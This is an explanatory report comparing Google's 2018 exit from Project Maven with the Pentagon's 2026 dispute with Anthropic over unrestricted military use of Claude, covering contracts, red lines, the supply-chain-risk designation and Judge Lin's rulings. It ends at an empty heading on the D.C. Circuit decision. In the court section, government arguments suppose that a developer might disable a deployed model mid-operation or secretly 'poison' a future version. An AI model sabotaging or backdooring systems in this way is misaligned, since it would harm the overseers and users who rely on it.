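# Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic and Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven: a comparison

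## 2018: Google's staff revolt and the end of its Maven contract

In 2018 thousands of Google employees pressed the company to stop supplying AI to analyse US drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, allow the military "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic's leadership refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from covered defence work. Journalists still refer to the Google episode when they cover such disputes. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a report on a new Pentagon contract at Google, opens with the events of 2018.

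### The programme and the contract

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a small office formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, with a first-year budget of about $70 million. The Pentagon had more video than its analysts could watch. Work later said that three teams of seven analysts working constantly could get through about 15 per cent of it, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Machine-learning software was to make the first pass, finding and labelling vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), a statement to the Senate, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who had run Maven, called it the Pentagon's "pathfinder project" for AI in intelligence work. Officials had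 not expected trouble. In Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018), Work describes the task as "the absolutely least objectionable thing" they could ask Google to do.

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, for 18 months. Accounts differ on how much it supplied. A company spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, for *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that Google was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data. Academics who backed the protesters replied, in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, that Google was also supplying engineering expertise. The academics seem to have been right. According to an internal timeline that a reporter obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google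 Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would test the product, and Google's engineers worked with the military on its user interface.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was for "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email published by The Intercept, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black also expected a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be the revenue Google hoped for, but Black's words ("spend is budgeted at 250 M per year") could as easily describe the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss the emails, which leaves the gap between $9 million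 and $15 million unexplained. Either amount was small for Google, and the contract's appeal was the work that might follow. Black tied it to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and noted that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification.

In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the subject was "red meat to the media", and Black predicted that Google's part in Maven "will eventually get out". Many employees learned of it in late February 2018, when word spread on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron made it public on 6 March in Gizmodo, a technology news site.

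### The letter and the resignations

Google's defence from the first day was that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Greene assured employees that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. This was a fair description of the software. People familiar with the programme told the Center for Public Integrity, in *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, that the algorithms tagged objects and did not select targets or order strikes. But Google's defence was a less complete account of the programme's purpose. Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's chief, had told an industry audience in 2017 that people and computers together would help weapon systems detect objects. Work thought the protesters were badly wrong but conceded their factual premise that analysing the footage "might end up with us taking a shot".

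The employees attacked this weak point in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter appeared in the New York Times on 4 April and in full in South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018). The signatories began from the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wrote that Greene's assurances excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for the purposes Greene had ruled out. They also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit, and that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made it no safer for a company with Google's reach into people's lives.

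The letter ended by demanding that Google cancel the project at once and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The second demand was by far the larger, since it would have applied to every future contract and to Google's suppliers too. Not everyone behind the protest wanted to go that far. Kate Conger, one of the two reporters who broke the story, said in PBS News Hour's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon's Project Maven account* that some staff wanted no military work at all, while others feared this use of AI in particular, because they foresaw a computer one day deciding whether to carry out a drone strike.

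Management argued back for two months. *'The business of war'*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes a spokesman as saying that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project. Greene hosted several debates between supporters and opponents of Maven. Google had said in March that it was drafting "policies and safeguards" for machine learning, and staff understood that they would hear more within weeks. By mid-May they had seen nothing, and about a dozen people were leaving in protest. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) describes these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. "I wasn't happy just voicing my concerns internally," one of those leaving said. They objected to AI in drone warfare and to how executives now treated dissent.

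Accounts of the revolt differ over its size, mostly because people kept signing. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 on 14 May, and Bloomberg reported more than 4,000 on 2 June, in an article Fortune published as *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The highest count, more than 4,600, comes from the broadcaster VOA on 26 June. Later accounts that give 3,000 are repeating the April number. Google then had about 70,000 employees, so even the highest count is under 7 per cent of the workforce. The reports nearly agree on resignations, giving "about a dozen" in May, "at least a dozen" in early June and 13 in VOA's report. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*,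 wrote of "dozens", which no other report supports.

On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division's weekly staff meeting that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". People at the meeting told Gizmodo that she attributed the decision to the backlash, The Washington Times (2018) reported. The concession was large but incomplete. Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company planned to work on Maven for nine more months. It also did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018).

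### The narrower line

Six days later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles. Most of the document sets out aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The part that answered the revolt is a list of applications Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where the risk was "material" Google would go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it;
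- weapons, and any other technology if its "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose that contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Immediately after the list, Google said it would continue working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Helping an army recruit is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the employees' opening sentence.

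Google's staff first objected to work on war, and its leadership then adopted a narrower limit, on weapons. Google's executives would dispute that the staff acted first. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote that the company had seen the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract. That may be so, but Google signed the contract without them and did not publish them until nine weeks after the staff's letter appeared in the press. Greene also rejected outright the demand to cancel the contract, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts".

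The Principles probably would not have ruled out Maven. Google had always held that the work was non-offensive, and labelling trucks in a video is quite different from directly facilitating injury. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Maven was "clearly not a weapons technology". The surveillance clause depended on norms that Google did not define. On this reading, Google gave up Maven because its staff objected, then adopted rules under which it might have kept the contract. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the Principles could hold the company to account or stop it from taking on similar programmes. Google alone decided what they meant and could rewrite them, as it did in February 2025 when it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance.

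Google's AI Principles did have some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, saying that it "couldn't be assured" the work would align with them. It also said that it lacked the required security clearances, and Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports both reasons without ranking them. Google's withdrawal from Maven was only partial. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email that another technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for part of it. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, adds that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The employees had wanted a policy that covered contractors as well as Google. The narrower policy allowed Google to stop building Maven's image recognition and still rent computers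 to the firm that took over.

### Washington's response

The Pentagon said little in public at first. A spokeswoman told VOA that it would be inappropriate to comment because Google was only a subcontractor. The harshest early criticism came from Work, who had left office in July 2017 and was by then advising the data firm Govini. In Washington on 26 June 2018, he accused Google's employees of creating "an enormous moral hazard to themselves". He said they had asked what would happen if their work took lives, but not if it saved 500 American or allied ones. He also pointed to Google's new AI centre in Beijing and said that the Chinese military would use whatever came out of it.

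Others at the same event were more measured. Christina Monaco, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, doubted that anyone could count lives saved in this way, since avoiding an action may save lives too. Captain Sean Heritage, who was running the Pentagon's technology outreach unit, said the objectors were "a small number" and that many in Silicon Valley were willing to work with the military.

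Pentagon officials were more upset in private than these remarks suggest. Five people familiar with the internal discussions described frustration, distress and even anger to the Center for Public Integrity, which also obtained a memo sent to about 50 defence officials on 28 June. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," the memo began. Some officials called Google unpatriotic. The department responded mostly with persuasion. It created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Jack Shanahan soon led, and gave it disaster response as a first major project. It also asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Joshua Marcuse, who managed that review, called the critics' concerns "really valid and legitimate". More than a dozen large defence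 firms offered to take over Google's work.

Some members of Congress pressed Google harder over a different issue, its partnership with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. On 20 June 2018 four Republicans and one Democrat complained in a letter to Pichai, which Senator Cotton's office (2018) published, that Google seemed "more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the U.S. military", and asked him to explain why it would work with one but not the other.

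Criticism still centred on China. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, said in November 2018 that he had "a hard time" with companies that shared intellectual property in China but would not work for their own military. At a Senate hearing on 14 March 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon. The acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, answered, "I haven't heard the word refuse", but saw "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". In the transcript from Hawley's office, *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), Dunford first calls the benefit of Google's work to the Chinese military indirect, then corrects himself, calling it "more of a direct benefit". He cited no particular transfer of technology. A week later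 he said that firms operating in China must normally accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property reaches the military. That argument concerns doing business in China in general, and would apply to many American companies with no connection to Maven.

Two days after the hearing, President Donald Trump tweeted that Google was helping China's military "but not the U.S." On 27 March Pichai met both Dunford and Trump. Trump then announced that Pichai was "totally committed" to the American military (Military Times, *Trump says Google is committed to US not Chinese military*, 2019) and added in a second tweet, "Meeting ended very well!" (Fortune, 2019). Hawley was less satisfied, and wrote to Pichai the next day to demand a public account of Google's work in China. In August he and two other senators wrote again about Huawei.

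Google faced no official penalty. Lawmakers sent letters asking questions but imposed no sanction. The Pentagon let the Maven contract run to its agreed end, and Google left the JEDI competition by choice. At a public event in November 2019, Jack Shanahan put much of the blame for the episode on secrecy. Neither side had explained what Maven was for, he said in FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven*, so "wild stories and assumptions" had spread. He called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine" and was glad that it had come before a war or a crisis. He also praised the products his team had received from Google. Walker, on stage with him, described the withdrawal as "a decision focused on a discrete contract". By then, Breaking Defense (2019) reported from the same event, Google was working with Shanahan's new centre on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation,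 and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on more basic AI projects.

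## 2019 to 2025: how AI companies returned to military work

### Maven after Google

Google's contract ended in March 2019, but Project Maven kept growing. According to press reports, Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, took Google's place. ECS Federal, which had hired Google as a subcontractor, stayed on. Anduril, a defence start-up, had joined in 2018, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. By 2024 at least 21 companies had worked on the programme.

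Google's exit did not stop Maven. In fiscal 2020, the first full budget year after Google left, the programme received $221 million, about three times its first-year funding. The Pentagon requested $250 million for fiscal 2021, and congressional negotiators agreed. Aileen Black's 2017 email had given the same figure, which suggests that Black meant the Pentagon's spending on all of Maven. Google's exit may have delayed the image-recognition work by some months while another company took over, but any delay was too small to show in the funding.

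In 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tried Maven in a live-fire exercise at Fort Bragg. The software identified a tank in satellite images, a person approved it as a target, and the software signalled a rocket launcher to fire. The process took 743 minutes, which the corps later cut to less than one. From 2022 Maven also took in captured documents, shipping intelligence and public information. That year the Pentagon divided the programme between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

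Most military users now know Maven as the Maven Smart System, the software Palantir built for it. It puts satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map, with coloured boxes around possible targets. Operators approve or reject each target, rank the approved ones and send them to the units that will fire. An attack has six steps: identifying a target, locating it, checking that it is lawful, ranking it, assigning it to a unit and firing. By 2024 Maven could perform four of them. In February of that year US forces used it to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria.

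Google's protesters had predicted something like this in 2018. The company had defended the software as non-offensive, which would be much harder to argue for this later version. Google's AI Principles might also have been an obstacle by then, since sending a target to a rocket battery comes close to "directly" facilitating injury.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven software, worth up to $480 million. That September Palantir announced another, worth up to $99.8 million, to extend access across the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the first contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. Officials told DefenseScoop that the combatant commands, which run US operations around the world, were using the system more and more (*‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven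 contract*, 2025). Maven then had over 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January.

The Pentagon can place orders up to a contract's ceiling but does not have to. "No acquisition decisions have been made," an Army official told DefenseScoop about the increase. According to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, the Pentagon has committed about $329 million, roughly a quarter of the new limit. Orders did follow the increase, including a licence the Marine Corps bought in September 2025 that gave every Marine access (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025).

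### Google's return

Google had never left military work entirely, and from 2020 it competed for more. In May 2020 it won a contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, for a system to detect and respond to cyber threats. The contract was worth only "seven figures", but Washington Technology's *Is Google laying a marker with new DOD cloud pact?* (2020) described it as a sign of a renewed push for defence business.

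Cloud computing was the larger opportunity. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, the contract Google had declined to bid for, and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which several companies could share. Google's cloud division took engineers off other assignments in September to prepare a bid, according to TechSpot's *Google wants in on the Pentagon's new cloud contract*. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, wrote that Google would "proudly work with the DoD" and would apply its AI Principles. According to GovCon Wire (2021), the uses he listed included personnel records, recruitment analysis and medical records. The Alphabet Workers Union, which had about 800 members, promised to fight the bid and said "we will win again," but in December 2022 the Pentagon gave Google a share of the contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

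Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, thought Google's managers had never fully agreed with the protesters. He told a conference that the managers had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018, according to *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him describing them as "excited" to compete for defence contracts again. Brown had an interest in saying so, since his job was to bring technology companies to the Pentagon.

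By then Google's employees had fewer ways to organise. In August 2019 the company posted rules that discouraged staff from debating politics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019). It also built a tool for flagging problem posts. Business Insider reported that Google set up a team to help moderators enforce the rules on thousands of internal mailing lists. Fortune (2019) reported that executives also ended the weekly staff-wide meetings and restricted which internal documents employees could open.

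Around Thanksgiving that year, Google fired four employees who had been active in workplace campaigns. One of them, Paul Duke, told Vice in *Fired Google Employees Are Filing Labor Complaints With the Government* that learning about Maven had first drawn him into organising, although the petition that preceded his dismissal concerned Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had committed "intentional and often repeated violations" of its data security policies (SiliconANGLE, 2020). In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, alleged that Google had illegally fired one of the four and a fifth employee to suppress activism. CBS News reported that the board also accused the company of surveilling and interrogating staff.

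It is hard to say how much of this was a response to Maven. Arguments had also broken out on Google's internal forums over an engineer's 2017 memo against its diversity policies, and over a $90 million severance payment to an executive accused of sexual misconduct. But Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says in a 2026 Fortune article (by a reporter with the same surname) that Google learned from the episode to "crack down on internal communication", and that it shut many mailing lists and its internal social network.

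In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them, and Google fired employees who it said had disrupted its offices. The company's tone had changed since 2018, although the comparison is imperfect because a sit-in is more disruptive than a petition. Greene had hosted debates about Maven, but Sundar Pichai now told staff that "this is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", according to Axios' *Google's idyllic campus image shattered by protester firings* (2024). Google also toned down Memegen, its internal message board, that year. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud* reports that more than 8,000 employees liked a post saying the changes would kill it.

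On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of banned applications, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the decision in *Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also argued that "democracies should lead" in the global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

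In place of the list, Google now promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. Both standards appeared in the 2018 document, but Google dropped the part that ruled out certain uses in advance. Hassabis and Manyika explained why Google might want national security work, but their post did not mention weapons, surveillance or the list itself. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, concluded that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people", according to Common Dreams.

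### The other developers, and Claude's route into Maven

OpenAI loosened its rules on military work before Google did. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "weapons development" and for "military and warfare". It then rewrote the policy, keeping the ban on weapons but dropping the one on military use, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to make its rules clearer and pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

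OpenAI had moved its limit from war to weapons, as Google's management had done in 2018. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons. Suchman, a member of ICRAC, whose academics had backed Google's protesters, thought it "disingenuous" to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the policy now stressed legal compliance over safety, when much of warfare is lawful. In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its general ban on military uses and opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors.

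In June 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to expose covert influence campaigns or to give early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

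Anthropic, like Google before it, reached Maven through another company's contract, in this case Palantir's. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform, hosted on Amazon's cloud. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists the intended tasks, including processing large amounts of complex data and spotting patterns in it. The system was cleared for data up to the "secret" level. Late that year the Pentagon began to build Claude into Maven.

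In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for national security customers. It said that agencies "at the highest level" of US national security were already using the models, and that the models "refuse less" when handling classified material. The company had now adapted both its contracts and its models to classified work, while still prohibiting some uses.

It was unclear how the ban on weapons applied to Claude in a targeting system. A model that summarises intelligence for an analyst does not fire weapons, and Anthropic described Claude's work as helping the military process data and make decisions. Google had made much the same argument in 2018. Anthropic accepted from the start that Claude's work would be close to targeting, and its later dispute with Hegseth was over other ways the Pentagon might use Claude.

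On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had received an award with the same ceiling a month earlier. The awards were for "agentic" AI, which can carry out steps of a task as well as write about them. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025), the Pentagon did not guarantee that it would spend the full $800 million and did not specify the areas of work. Seven years after the Maven revolt, Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public sector business, described the company's award as part of a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

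### Why the companies changed course

Google's leaders gave geopolitics as a reason. Hassabis and Manyika did not name China, but Robert Work and General Dunford had both named it when they criticised Google in 2018 and 2019. The companies also pointed to the technology. Google described AI as a platform that countless organisations now build on, and a person familiar with Anthropic's thinking told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that more capable and reliable models had made wider national security use safe.

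Outsiders more often cite money as a motive. McKay, in *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*, wrote that AI vendors were "eyeing both fiscal opportunities and a deeper role in national security", and the Alphabet Workers Union said that only the bottom line mattered to Google. The July 2025 awards are weak evidence of a financial motive, since OpenAI's whole award came to 2 per cent of its annualised revenue, then $10 billion. Any commercial appeal must have come from later contracts.

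The war in Ukraine is a less direct explanation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not cite it when they announced their new terms. The war did give the Pentagon an early wartime use for the Maven Smart System, which helped the US find Russian equipment and pass the locations to Ukrainian forces.

Among political factors, Breaking Defense points to Hegseth's orders to buy more commercial technology, though it traces the policy to reformers in Congress and the Obama administration. Axios wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's latest plans were meant to serve the Trump administration's push for AI in government. Under those plans, the military could use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a person involved, make recommendations from foreign intelligence, and produce war games and training material. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had begun to loosen their rules under President Biden. Only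 Google waited until Trump was back in office, dropping its pledges about two weeks after the inauguration.

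## 2026: Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

### The directive and the red lines

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction on Claude and to let the military and its contractors use it "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out this history, most of which neither side disputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

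Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision. Anthropic's leadership had written both limits into its terms for Pentagon work from the start, and the Pentagon had worked under them since 2024. With those terms in place, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and gave it the July 2025 award. Google's managers, by contrast, had published their limits only after their staff revolted.

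By January 2026, the rest of Anthropic's policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It also allowed Claude's use in the Maven Smart System, where operators approve each target. The Google employees who opposed any military work in 2018 would have objected to nearly all of this.

The war with Iran, which the US and Israel began on 28 February 2026, showed how much the red lines allowed. The US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly still ran Claude. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed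 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International, which called the attack unlawful. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with that strike, but that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. He was correct, because the terms prohibit attacks made without a human decision but do not limit attacks that a person approves.

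### Who decides

The Pentagon's main argument was that voters elect a president to command the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, and that a supplier that adds its own limits takes some of that authority for itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

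The Pentagon also argued that a supplier's limits could fail troops in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave two examples in statements to the court. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another Pentagon supplier. The second example is weak because Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. The first is better because, although Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility, a commander who must call a supplier during an attack depends on the supplier's answer.

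Amodei accepted much of the argument about democracy. In a public statement he agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He defended the red line on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

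The two sides could in principle have settled the question of weapons, since the Pentagon also wants weapons that work, but they differed over who should judge when Claude was ready. Surveillance was harder to settle because Anthropic's complaint was that the law permits too much, and a promise to obey the law could not answer that. Hegseth's complaint that he was dealing with an ideology as well as a product had some basis, since Anthropic's reasons were not purely technical. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Anthropic held that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

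### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats required conflicting justifications, that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

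On 26 February Amodei refused in public, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a defence contractor from buying Claude for its accounts department. The government later conceded in court that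 no statute authorised such a ban.

After the announcement, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin's ruling dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeal court's opinion, gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

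Google faced nothing comparable in 2018. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it, if all took effect, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the consequences of working with it.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that each let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain technology contracts, as a contractor or a subcontractor. The secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The two laws are worded differently, and challenges under the newer one go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

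| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress enacted in response to concerns it raised in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
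| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by 2–1 |

Using such powers against an American company was new. Congress wrote § 3252 because it feared that global supply chains had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called § 4713 "rarely used" and pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government answered that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This was a real problem because Claude had reached Maven through Palantir, but Michael's memo did not mention it. Lin noted that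 the normal rules for barring contractors also restrict subcontracts.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims and found a permanent injunction justified. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

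Lin relied largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as the company acted in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no Pentagon record that identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage, since Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential and Michael had kept negotiating after the determination.

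The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could attempt something similar. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

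She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at covert attacks, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but he had not discussed any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth had relied on Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties began, which she found violated its right to due process.

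Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as long as it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

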